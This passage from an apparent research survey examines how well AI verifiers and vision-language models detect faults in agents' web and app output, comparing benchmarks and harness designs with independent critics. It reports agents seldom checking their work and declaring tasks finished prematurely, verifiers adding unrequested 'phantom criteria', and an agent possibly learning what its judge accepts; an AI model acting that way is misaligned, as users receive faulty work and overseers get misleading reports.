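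People can judge work too generously when it looks methodical. Browserbase's annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters, and the annotator was inclined to trust the result until the verifier's reasoning showed a cheaper car in the same list. The annotators may sometimes have deferred to the verifier, but anyone could confirm the cheaper Porsche in the screenshot.

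### Knowing which evidence a requirement needs

All these systems depend on the verifier knowing which evidence would settle a requirement, and it may look elsewhere even when it has access to the right source. Sanayei and colleagues compared the F1 scores of five verifiers on 2,586 requirements from personal-assistant tasks. A verifier scores high only if it finds most of the unmet requirements and is usually right when it reports one. Their own verifier scored 0.96. An older one that could inspect both the saved state and the trace scored 0.52, while one that could inspect only the state scored 0.92. The older verifier was designed to judge generated code, so the tasks didn't suit it, but a general verifier faces the same difficulty with every unfamiliar program.

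Sun and colleagues tested checking scripts that a model wrote without first inspecting the application. On ScienceBoard, these scripts accepted 21.7% of the failed runs, four times the share that VeriCUA accepted, and some looked for the data in the wrong place. The scripts also had no option to abstain, so the difference can't be attributed to inspection alone.

Mistakes in the requirements themselves are harder to notice. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add "phantom criteria" that nobody asked for. When a user wanted a live music event and songs by its artists, an early version of their verifier also required ticket information and web links, and penalised the agent for leaving them out. The researchers now tell the model to include only what the task needs. VeriCUA's instructions contain a similar restriction.

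That restriction could cause trouble for the shop owner, who asked for a "Pay" button but never said that customers must be able to see it. A model told not to invent requirements might write "The checkout page contains a Pay button" and check it with a DOM query, which would find the button under the banner. Because this attested evidence settles the requirement as written, the verifier would have no reason to abstain and would repeat the original agent's mistake. A model that considered the button's purpose would add that customers must be able to see and press it, and would then need the topmost-element query or a screenshot.

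An agent can test its check before relying on it. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three model-driven agents to produce practice tasks for computer-using agents, along with a program to judge the result of each task. The first agent writes the task and the program, and the second reviews their logic. The third acts on a live machine to find out whether the goal is reachable and whether the program judges the outcome correctly. The shop's agent could do something similar by placing a banner over the Pay button on purpose. If its DOM query still passed, it would know that it needed different evidence, but it could only run this test if it had already thought that a banner might cover the button.

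People still seem to be better than AI agents at writing good criteria, which Rosset and colleagues estimate accounted for about half of their verifier's improvement in agreement with human labels. The lead researcher needed 32 experiments over three weeks. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, tried to write the verifier's instructions from scratch and reached about 70% of the researcher's quality in a day. It mostly adjusted the wording to fix individual failures, whereas the researcher drew general rules from them, such as separating trivial complaints from serious faults. When the agent started from the researcher's best version, it improved on it.

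## How often vision-language models catch visual faults

A screenshot helps only if the verifier can detect the faults in it, and this is the first factual question on which the three positions disagree. People who want agents to check the rendered result expect a model to detect that the Pay button is missing, while people who prefer text checks expect it to miss the fault or report one that isn't there. People who want to match the evidence to each requirement need to know how often models make each mistake, and for which kinds of fault.

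How often a model catches a visual fault depends on what it can compare the screenshot with. If the shop's agent is changing a finished checkout page, the model has a baseline image and only needs to find the difference between two pictures. If the page is new but the owner has written that customers must be able to see a Pay button, the model knows what to look for. Without a baseline or a written requirement, it has to work out from general knowledge that a checkout page needs a way to pay and that this one has none.

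### One changed style at a time

The most detailed test of comparison with a baseline is *DiffSpot*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They gave models pairs of web page screenshots that were either identical or differed in one small respect. To make the pairs, they collected pages from a list of two million domains and had a language model rewrite each page as a self-contained HTML file. A program then changed one property of one element. Twelve of the 13 kinds of change affect style, such as colour, font size or corner rounding, and the other alters the wording. Each kind comes in three sizes. For letter spacing, the easy version changes the gap between letters by 0.2 of the font size and the hard version by 0.06, which in 16-pixel type is 3.2 pixels and just under one pixel.

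A style change can have no visible effect, or it can move other elements. To exclude these cases, the program rendered both versions, got the chosen element's position from the browser, and kept the pair only if pixels had changed inside the element's box and nowhere else. After further filtering, 20,629 pairs remained. The researchers sampled 100 for each kind and size of change, 3,900 in all, and added 500 identical pairs by rendering the same page twice.

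Thirteen models were asked to list every difference they could see in each pair and not to guess. They were told only that a change "may have been made", because telling a model that something has changed encourages it to invent a difference. Another language model judged whether each answer described the real change, accepting ordinary wording such as "thicker text" for a change in font weight. Three people reviewed 477 of these judgments, and at least two of the three agreed with 97.1% of them.

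The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Easy changes found | Medium | Hard | All changes found | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
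| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The best model missed three in five changes, and every model found fewer than a quarter of the hard ones. InternVL3.5 rarely reported any change, so it raised no false alarms.

These rates don't apply to every visual fault. *DiffSpot* includes only changes that stay within one element, so it has no cases where a notice pushes a button off the screen, and none of its 13 kinds of change makes a button disappear altogether. Models might find those faults more easily. However, an answer counted as correct even if it also listed differences that didn't exist, so the table's false alarms exclude any that models raised on changed pages.

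### Why a bigger change isn't always easier to find

Recall varied far more with the visual property changed than with the kind of website. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes to the spacing of items in a row, which move the whole row. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes in wording, and Kimi K2.5 found 58.3% of the changes in opacity. No model found more than 26.7% of the changes to the direction of a colour gradient. The median model found 13.3% of the changes in corner rounding and 4.0% of the changes in line height. Average recall across the models ranged only from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolio sites.

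The number of pixels a change affected had little or no relation to how often the models caught it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the average share of the page that each kind of change altered with average recall and found a correlation of −0.08. They also tried a measure based on CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers, and found a correlation of +0.06.

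Their explanation is that, to catch a fault, the model has to perceive the property and be able to name it. A changed word alters few pixels, but a model can read both versions and notice that they differ. Turning a gradient from horizontal to vertical changes pixels across a whole panel, but the panel still has the same objects, words and colours, so a description of it hardly changes. The explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

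The near-zero correlation holds only across different kinds of change. Within the same kind, size matters a great deal, as the drop from easy to hard changes shows. With only 13 kinds, the data can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. In practice, an agent can't tell from a pixel diff which changes a model is likely to overlook.

*DiffSpot* made every change by editing a style or some text, so a text check that compared the computed styles and wording before and after would find nearly all of them, including the line-height changes that most models missed. However, the check wouldn't show which changes mattered.

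### What a pass is worth

How far a developer can trust a model's verdict depends on how common faults are, as well as on the model's recall and false alarm rate. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pages and 200 of them have a fault of the kind in *DiffSpot*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a recall of 40.7% and a false alarm rate of 1.6%, would flag 81 of the faulty pages and 13 of the 800 sound ones. So 86% of the 94 flagged pages would be faulty, and so would 119 (13.1%) of the 906 pages that passed.

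In general, let p be the share of pages with a fault, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. The share of passed pages that are faulty is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and the share of alarms that are right is

pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

With p at 20%, four of the models compare as follows.

| Model | Passed pages that are faulty | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 86% |
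| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.7% | 95% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 42% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.5% | 15% |

Without any check, 20% of the pages would be faulty. Among pages that Gemini 3.1 Pro passes, the fault rate is only about a third lower, so an agent shouldn't assume that a page is sound because this model passes it, though it should usually act when the model flags a fault. GLM-4.6V-Flash flags a larger share of sound pages than of faulty ones, so a page that it passes is slightly more likely to be faulty than one picked at random.

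Other assumptions change these figures considerably. If all the faults were as visible as the easy changes, 9.1% of the pages that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed would be faulty. If only 2% of the pages had a fault, just 34% of the model's alarms would be right. The false alarm rate is also likely to be higher in real work, because it was measured on pairs of identical pictures, and two screenshots of a live page often differ in harmless ways.

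### Telling harmless changes from real ones

*Beyond Pixel Diffs* tests this harder version of the task. Zhang and colleagues (not the Tencent group) scored each method on how often it ignored harmless changes, such as a slight shift in position, and how often it reported meaningful ones, such as a missing form.

| Method | Harmless changes ignored | Meaningful changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel diff | 0.0% | 100.0% |
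| Pixel diff with a tolerance | 6.7% | 97.9% |
| Four models trained for the task | 85.8% to 97.4% | 93.6% to 96.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained for the task | 21.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained for the task | 99.6% | 65.7% |

The four trained models follow designs that other researchers developed for describing differences between satellite images or photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained them on 6,963 of the benchmark's own examples, and these models did far better than the pixel diffs or the two general-purpose models, which are small models from 2024. Of those two, Llama wrongly reported most of the harmless changes, and Qwen missed a third of the meaningful ones.

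The trained models' scores of about 95% are much less impressive than a comparison with the 40.7% in *DiffSpot* suggests. A model got credit here for reporting any change, even if it described the wrong one. The trained models had also practised on the same 37 types of change, on pages written by a language model, with exactly one change per page. Real shop pages would be less predictable.

The two benchmarks also define faults differently. A model should report a subtle change in font weight in *DiffSpot* but ignore it in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, so a model that always treats such changes the same way can't do well on both. Somebody has to tell the agent which differences matter for the page it is checking.

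For *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, GPT-5.1 edited each page's HTML and described the edit without seeing the page. Human reviewers then compared the before and after pictures with the description and discarded about 22% of the samples. The most common of the three kinds of failure was an edit that didn't show properly in the picture, so it must account for at least a third of the discards, or about 7% of all samples. The text alone didn't reveal these failures, because the code and the description agreed. People caught them by looking at the pictures, but a model might not have noticed them.

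### The same page in two browsers

Grewal and colleagues tested their tool XBIDetective on real websites, using a second browser as the reference. They started with 1,052 sites that people had reported as displaying wrongly in Firefox. When they took their own screenshots, 243 sites still looked different in Firefox and Chrome, 538 looked the same, and 271 gave no usable picture, for example because they blocked automated visitors. The tool had to label each site as consistent, slightly different, significantly different or refusing to support the browser.

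With a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before it answers, the tool chose the right label 77% of the time. A version that doesn't reason first, but that the researchers had trained on 88 of the bug reports, reached 79%. Its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 72% and its recall 59%, both averaged over the four labels. Always answering "consistent" would have been right for 69% of the usable sites, so the accuracy figures overstate how well the tool detects inconsistencies. The reasoning version labelled about half of the inconsistent sites (121) as consistent. The differences it missed were not all subtle, and included 34 differences in layout, 13 images that had failed to appear and seven sites that had failed to load.

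When the reasoning version reported an inconsistency on a site that had one, its description was right 92% of the time. It avoided many false alarms by first identifying advertisements and moving elements. Without the advertisement step, accuracy fell to 68%, and it labelled 56 consistent sites as significantly different, up from 5.

An agent checking its own changes has an easier job. When Grewal and colleagues compared two versions of Firefox instead of two browsers, they saw fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults, because the screenshots mostly had the same size and shape. Fewer sites also blocked the tool, leaving 998 pairs to compare instead of 818.

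### Comparing the page with a written request

If there is no earlier picture, a written requirement can narrow the search. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,676 test cases for websites that models build over ten rounds of requests. For example, a request for badges that show the status of each discussion thread becomes two test cases: a badge appears next to every thread title, and badges for different statuses look different. An agent operates the finished site, looks at it and decides whether each statement is true. Its verdicts showed moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators' verdicts.

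Unlike spotting a difference, this task doesn't require the model to search the whole page for anything unusual, but the model will not report a fault that no test case mentions. GPT-4o drafted the test cases, and the researchers had to edit 73% of them. Even after that, a second annotator judged only 94.7% of a sample to be valid, so about one in twenty could lead to a wrong verdict even if the model perceives the page correctly.

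### Finding faults with no reference

Visual faults are hardest to catch from a picture alone. In *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs*, Macklon and Bezemer (2025) studied 20 open-source programs that draw on an HTML canvas. They made each program draw its objects wrongly in four ways: invisible, half transparent, streaked with lines, or too small and in the wrong place. This gave them 80 faulty screenshots and 20 clean ones.

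GPT-4o judged 26% of the cases correctly from the screenshot alone, while a model that passed everything would have scored 20%. Adding the program's README file and a description of common visual bugs left the score at 26%. Also adding a screenshot of the program working properly raised it to 39%. With all three additions, GPT-4o passed at least 95% of the clean screenshots and caught an average of 14% to 33% of the faults, depending on the kind, with invisible objects caught most often.

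Video game experiments isolate the effect of a reference more clearly. *RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) planted glitches such as missing body parts and floating characters in a game, then collected 500 frames with a glitch and 500 without. Each model judged every frame once alone and once beside a clean reference frame from a similar moment.

| Model | Glitches found, frame alone | Glitches found, with a clean frame | Alarms that were right, frame alone | Alarms that were right, with a clean frame |
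|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 76% | 88% | 72% |

When GPT-5 saw only a frame of a robot missing its right arm, it passed the frame and reported that all the geometry was present. When it also saw a picture of the intact robot, it noticed the empty shoulder socket. Gemini 3 Flash found almost every glitch when it had a reference, but going by its figures, it also flagged about 70% of the clean frames. Yu and colleagues suggest that it treated harmless differences, such as a small change in viewpoint, as faults.

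A faulty reference image can make the model less accurate. In a further test on recorded gameplay, a program automatically chose the reference from earlier frames that the model had judged free of glitches, but a third of those references contained glitches. With a clean reference, the model found 94% of the glitches and wrongly flagged 58% of the glitch-free frames. With a glitchy reference, it found 82% and wrongly flagged 84%. An agent that saves its first screenshot as a baseline without reviewing it runs the same risk.

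Results from game studios suggest that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to performance in practice. According to *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o judged 82.9% of the glitch images in a public benchmark correctly. On 100 images from the researchers' own industrial data, half of them faulty, its accuracy was 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The same public benchmark also includes a task that requires comparison with approved screenshots, for which the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 45.2%.

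Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) worked with the game company Electronic Arts on *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, which tested GPT-4.1-mini on 19,738 frames from 41 hours of test recordings. Half of the model's flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was 72%. It flagged only 2,002 frames, which a person could review in an afternoon, and the studio would otherwise have left most of the footage unwatched. But if the published averages hold across all the frames, the model missed several times as many faulty frames as it found. This estimate is rough because those averages give every video equal weight.

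Nearly half of the faults it reported were error messages that the testing software printed on the screen. Lu and colleagues note that ordinary text recognition could find these more efficiently. The studio could presumably also read them from the log.

### How well people do

Whether these models are poor at finding faults depends on how many a person would have found. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) is one of the few papers to have measured this. It uses multiple-choice questions about pairs of nearly identical pictures, including photographs, game scenes, aerial views and simple shapes. People answered 95.5% of a sample correctly. The best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, scored 77.8%, and guessing would give 43.3%.

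The gap between people and models was widest for spatial questions and smaller for the kind of fault on the checkout page. When an object had moved or turned, people scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 59.9%. When something had appeared or disappeared, people scored 97%, GPT-5 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 87.5%. Missing objects were harder to notice in crowded pictures. With simple shapes, GPT-4o noticed a missing object almost every time if there were four or fewer, but less than 60% of the time if there were more than 32. Many web pages have more than 32 elements.

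Having answers to choose from helps the models a great deal, because the options suggest what to look for. When Kim and colleagues asked the models to describe the difference in their own words, GPT-5 scored only 43.0%, close to the best result in *DiffSpot*, where models also answered freely.

*DiffSpot* has no human baseline, and most people may miss some of its hard changes, such as one step in a scale of similar shades. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's success at spotting changes depends on attention and meaning as well as on how many pixels differ. A missed change that no customer would notice matters much less than a missed button, and the 13.1% of passed pages that are faulty may include some that nobody would complain about.

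Even trained reviewers with time to look don't always agree. For *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, two annotators separately judged whether the description matched the visible change in each of 100 samples, deliberately chosen to include many bad ones. They disagreed on 14.

### Zooming in, marking the changes and looking again

Enlarging the picture seems likely to help, since a small icon may cover only a few hundred pixels, and there is limited evidence that it does. Wu and colleagues gave their checking agent tools to crop a screenshot and compare images, and its agreement with people on design requirements improved by 1.7%. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, the trained models generally described changes better when given screenshots at 768 by 768 pixels than at 256 by 256.

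Kim and colleagues tried several other aids with GPT-5 in its ordinary mode, which scored 71.3% without help. Asking it to reason before answering raised the score to 73.1%. Adding a picture of the differences between the two images barely changed the score, at 71.2%, and joining the images side by side in one file lowered it to 68.2%.

Drawing boxes around the regions that had changed most also made little difference to the overall score, which was 71.5%. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 86.5% when something had appeared or disappeared, but lowered it from 84.5% to 77.8% for differences in image quality. Those differences change pixels all over the picture, so the boxes are often in the wrong place. An agent comparing two screenshots from the same browser is closer to the case where boxes helped. It could use a pixel diff to find the regions that changed and ask the model only what happened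 in each one.

Asking the same model again helps little. Macklon and Bezemer ran every canvas screenshot four times. With the best set of instructions, an average single attempt was right 39% of the time. At least one of the four attempts was right in 46% of cases, compared with the 86% expected if the attempts had been independent, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Review by a different model helped modestly at Electronic Arts, where the share of correct alarms rose from 50% to 55% when GPT-5-mini reviewed GPT-4.1-mini's decisions. The share fell to 47% when GPT-4.1-mini reviewed its own decisions.

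### Results that newer models may have overtaken

Most of the low scores come from models that are now old. The canvas study used GPT-4o, XBIDetective used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Electronic Arts used GPT-4.1-mini. Current models would probably do better on all three tasks, and better than the two small models in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*. The gap of almost 18 points between people and GPT-5 has probably also narrowed. *DiffSpot*, from May 2026, is the most recent of the web page tests that used leading models, but the makers of its top models have since released newer ones.

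*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), published in September, reports results for some later models. Its 1,756 multiple-choice questions concern pairs of photographs and drawings, not web pages. The last row of the table gives the score for choosing answers by their capital letters and punctuation alone, without the pictures.

| Model | All questions | Something appeared or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
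| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| No pictures | 38.2% | 61.2% |

Newer models aren't always better at catching visual faults. Kimi K3 did worse than Kimi K2.5 overall and when something had appeared or disappeared. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, roughly matched the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and did best on the questions most like the missing Pay button, though scores on those questions are weaker evidence than they seem because the wording of the answers gave so much away. A good average can also hide near-total failure on one type of fault. Grok 4.3 did well on moving objects and text but noticed added noise in only 5.3% of cases.

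Scores near 90% don't show that models can now find small faults on web pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% here but found 40.7% of the changes in *DiffSpot*, where it had no list of answers to choose from.

The closest evidence for a more recent model on web applications comes from *GUITAR-Bench*, where Opus 5.5 missed 27.4% of planted defects. Not all of those misses were failures of perception, so the figure is only a rough guide. If a model missed the same share of faults in the 1,000-page example and had Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarm rate, 6.5% of the pages it passed would still be faulty.

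## Whether seeing the result improves agents' work

A model that misses many visual faults can still improve an agent's work if the agent looks at the result, recognises some of the faults and fixes them without breaking anything else. People who want agents to check the rendered result expect a clear gain, while those who prefer text checks expect a small one, or even harm when the model misreads the picture. Researchers have tested this by letting agents or their critics see the output in some runs and not in others.

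### Agents seldom look

Agents rarely check their work unprompted. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded how seven coding models worked on command-line tasks. After a step that changed a file, agents ran a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run only 6.2% to 13.6% of the time, depending on the model. Including checks made in the same step as the edit raises the range to 7.3% to 16.5%. The tasks were not visual, so these figures don't show how often agents check their work with screenshots.

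In *Bowerbird*, researchers at Ant Group measured how often their base model, when given website tasks, looked at the page after its last edit. It did so in 10.6% of 189 runs, and in none of the 23 runs on full-stack sites, which have a server and stored data as well as pages. The researchers show several delivered pages with obvious faults, each of which a single screenshot would have revealed.

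Being able to see a result helps an agent catch faults only if it looks. If looking exposes 40.7% of faults, the best model's recall in *DiffSpot*, an agent that looks in 10.6% of its runs would catch about 4% of all faults. The obvious remedy is to tell agents to look.

### Four places to put a check

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University and Alibaba tested that remedy against several others. They varied the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and sets the conditions for accepting its work. Their 17 designs fall into four layers.

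| Layer | When it acts | Who checks | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | Before the work starts | The agent | Tells the agent to run its work, look at anything a person would look at, and fix what is wrong |
| Reminders | During the work | The agent | Repeats this advice after edits, up to four times |
| Completion gates | When the agent tries to stop | The agent | Asks for another check, or tells the agent that the task isn't complete |
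| Independent review | Before acceptance | A separate critic | Sends the critic's findings to the agent for repair |

The critic starts with no memory of the work. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in some designs also the agent's trajectory, a record of its reasoning and actions. It can run the work in the same environment but may not alter it. One model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was the critic for all seven agents. In the standard design, the agent gets one set of findings, and the harness accepts the agent's next delivery without a second review.

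Independent review raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of coding tasks graded by test programs. It cost at most 1.25 times as much as a baseline without extra checks. The best completion gate raised accuracy by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but gates of that type, which reject the agent's first attempt to finish, cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline.

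One Terminal-Bench task shows what a critic can add. The agent, MiniMax-M2.5, had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. It tested its pattern and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern found nothing. The agent corrected the pattern and passed. In a run without a critic, the same model's pattern passed all of the model's own tests but failed the grader. The shop's agent similarly missed a problem when it tested its own button.

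### Eighteen visual tasks judged by people

Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 visual tasks that includes a brick-breaking game, a spreadsheet, a cloth simulation, a desk lamp configurator and an animated concert poster. Raters from a company's internal data team compared pairs of artifacts made by the same model for the same task, one from a run with a verification design and one from a run without it. The raters didn't know which was which.

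Raters operated both artifacts using a checklist. For example, on a project board that allows three cards in one column, they dragged in a fourth to see whether the board rejected it and displayed a reason. They could prefer either artifact, call a tie, or record that both had failed. Net preference is the share of comparisons that a design won minus the share it lost. If raters preferred the checked version in 45% of cases and the unchecked one in 25%, the net preference would be +20 points.

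The last column below averages the per-model results again without Qwen3.8-Max, for reasons that follow.

| Design | Net preference, seven models | Without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Reminder after each edit | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Recheck before finishing | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Critic given the changes | +21.2 | +11.0 |
| Critic given the changes, must view the result | +23.8 | +12.7 |
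| Critic given the changes and trajectory | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| Critic given the changes and trajectory, must view the result | +21.6 | +9.8 |

All three self-checking designs told the agent to render anything a person would look at, look at the result and try its interactions. This is close to the advice companies give their users, and on average it made no clear difference to how people judged the work. The effect of the reminder varied by model, raising MiniMax-M2.5 by 12.5 points and lowering GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max by the same amount.

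One model accounts for much of the critics' success. Qwen3.8-Max gained at most 4.3 points from checking its own work but between 71.1 and 92.0 points from independent review, so raters preferred its independently reviewed artifacts nearly every time. This would make sense if its unreviewed artifacts often failed outright, since raters were instructed to choose a rough but usable deliverable over an unusable one. For the other six models, the critics' advantage is roughly half as large or less, and the weakest critic design is hardly better than the best self-check.

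### Looking, or having someone else look

VisualBench also separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of viewing images, and most of the gain came from having another model check the work. Only critics required to inspect the work visually had a tool for viewing images. The others could run the work and test it with commands. A critic that was given only the changes and had no viewing tool scored +21.2, against +2.7 for the best self-check. Requiring visual inspection added 2.6 points for that critic and 8.4 points for one that also read the trajectory. Without Qwen3.8-Max, it added 1.8 and 6.2 points.

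Extra time for repairs can't explain this, because the recheck before finishing also sent the agent back to work. A better ability to interpret images doesn't seem to be the reason either. Some of the coding models can't take images, so a tool rendered the artifact for them and returned a description written by Qwen3.7-Plus, the same model that served as the critic. These agents had much the same visual ability available to them as the critic, but they still decided for themselves what to look at and what counted as finished. The critic was instructed to treat each of the agent's claims as a hypothesis and try to disprove it.

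A critic may also become less independent when it reads the agent's trajectory. On the visual tasks, critics that saw the trajectory did worse than those that saw only the changes, perhaps because they adopted some of the agent's beliefs. Viewing the result helped them more than it helped the other critics, which is consistent with that explanation. But on Terminal-Bench, critics with the trajectory did better, so the explanation is far from settled.

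Seeing the result had a small effect partly because of the tasks. The raters' checklists mostly concern behaviour, and raters were instructed not to let visual polish outweigh missing functions unless appearance was the purpose of the task. A critic can find out that a spreadsheet fails to recalculate by running commands, without seeing it. Seeing the result would presumably help more on a benchmark of posters and slides.

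The test is also small, with at most 252 artifacts per design from 18 tasks, two runs per task and seven models. If a win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the 252 verdicts were independent, the standard error of their average would be at most 1/√252, or 6.3 points, and up to 8.9 points for the difference between two designs. Chance could therefore account for all three self-checking results and both gains from required viewing. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the seven models worked on the same 18 tasks. Viewing improved the result for five of the seven models in each comparison but lowered it for DeepSeek V4-Flash in both.

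The self-checking designs gave agents without vision a description of the result, so they did not fully test the effect of seeing it. A description can leave out a detail that matters, and the agent can't look at the result to find it.

### Adding pictures one step at a time

Two other experiments kept the same coding model and gave it progressively more visual feedback. *Coding with Eyes* tested Gemini 3 Flash on building 984 desktop applications from screenshots and written instructions. An application counted as resolved only if it passed every step of a script that operated its controls and checked its elements, colours and layout. One agent looked for faults and another repaired them. In the text-only version, the system could read code and run commands. In the second, an agent operated the application, watched the screen and described each fault in words. In the full version, the repairing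 agent also received a screenshot of the fault.

| Feedback | Applications resolved | Visual score | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's first attempt) | 21.68% | 0.428 | $0.015 |
| Text only | 24.79% | 0.519 | $0.135 |
| Visual debugging, faults described in words | 27.64% | 0.539 | $0.196 |
| Visual debugging with screenshots of the faults | 28.29% | 0.558 | $0.206 |

Visual debugging resolved 28 more of the 984 applications and cost 45% more. Screenshots of the faults helped resolve only about six more. Pictures helped the system find faults, but once an agent had described a fault in words, seeing it added little, except for faults in appearance, where the visual score kept rising. A screenshot can show the repairing agent that a label is the wrong colour, but not why a button does nothing, because a broken button looks the same as a working one.

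This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the result, because the visual version could also click and type, while the text-only version could not. The rate of successful clicks also rose, from 59.6% to 73.6%. However, the 73.6% and the figure for colours match the results of a different system, Cursor's agent, to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors.

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of screenshots and interaction separately. Its agent built websites from written requests, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the code. The simplest version received only the messages that the software printed when it ran. The second added a vision-language model that described a screenshot of the landing page, scored it and suggested improvements. The third also added an agent that tried out the site's functions once the page looked satisfactory.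 The benchmark has 647 test cases, and accuracy counts a partial success as half.

| Feedback and safeguards | Accuracy | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|
| Execution messages | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| With screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| With interactive testing | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| With a return to an earlier version after repeated errors | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| With the best version kept at the end | 52.6% | 3.8 |

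Screenshots made the sites look better but hardly made them work better. The functional gain of 0.7 points is equivalent to fewer than five test cases, while interactive testing added the equivalent of 21. Qwen2.5-VL-32B both gave the agent its feedback and judged the benchmark's functional tests, so part of what the agent learned may have been what this judge would accept. A different model, GPT-4o, scored appearance.

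Slides show the same split between kinds of quality. *ReDeck* (2026), which turns documents into presentations, tested different ways of giving the agent feedback. Showing the agent the rendered slide after each action raised the SCR score, which tracks spatial correction, from 64.1 to 80.2, but lowered the Des score for design from 62.8 to 59.4. With feedback only from a critic, once per turn, SCR fell to 60.8 and Des rose to 63.5. The full system, which uses both kinds of feedback, did better than either alone. Results became steadily worse when the agent saw the slides after every fourth or eighth action instead of after each one.

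The gains from these experiments can't be averaged, because some are measured in net preference and others in accuracy. It is more useful to compare the effect of letting agents see the result with the effects of other changes the same researchers tried.

| Experiment | Gain from seeing the result | Gain from another change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, net preference | 2.6 or 8.4 (critic must view) | 18.5 (critic without viewing, over the best self-check) |
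| *Coding with Eyes*, applications resolved | 2.9 (visual debugging), then 0.7 (screenshots of faults) | 3.1 (text-only debugging, over the first attempt) |
| Lu and colleagues, accuracy | 0.7 (screenshots), then 3.3 (interactive testing) | 2.7 (returning to and keeping better versions) |

Seeing the result never produced the largest gain by itself. When an agent or critic could both see and operate the result, the gain was about as large as that from a good text-based debugging loop or a rule for keeping the best version. The effect on appearance was larger. *LiveWorkspace* fits this pattern only loosely, since screenshots raised its similarity score by just 0.4 points in the repair test.

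### What a still picture can't show

The condition for when a trace is enough also applies to a screenshot. A screenshot is usually enough to check the colour of the Pay button but not what happens after a click, because a working button can look identical to one that isn't connected to the payment function.

To test how a program responds to a user's action, an agent needs the action and a view of the program before and after it. In the VisualBench checklist for the spreadsheet, for example, the rater types 5 in one cell, a formula that doubles it in a second, and a formula that adds 1 to the doubled value in a third. The second and third cells should show 10 and 11. The rater then changes the 5 to 7, and the two cells should change to 14 and 15. If they still show 10 and 11, only a picture taken after the change reveals the fault.

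Each independent on/off switch on a page doubles the number of possible states. Ten switches give 1,024, so an agent can't take a screenshot of every state and has to choose which to check. It may also fail to reach the state that shows a fault. In *Coding with Eyes*, the operating agent starts the application at each inspection and can take at most five steps, so it will miss a fault that appears only after six actions.

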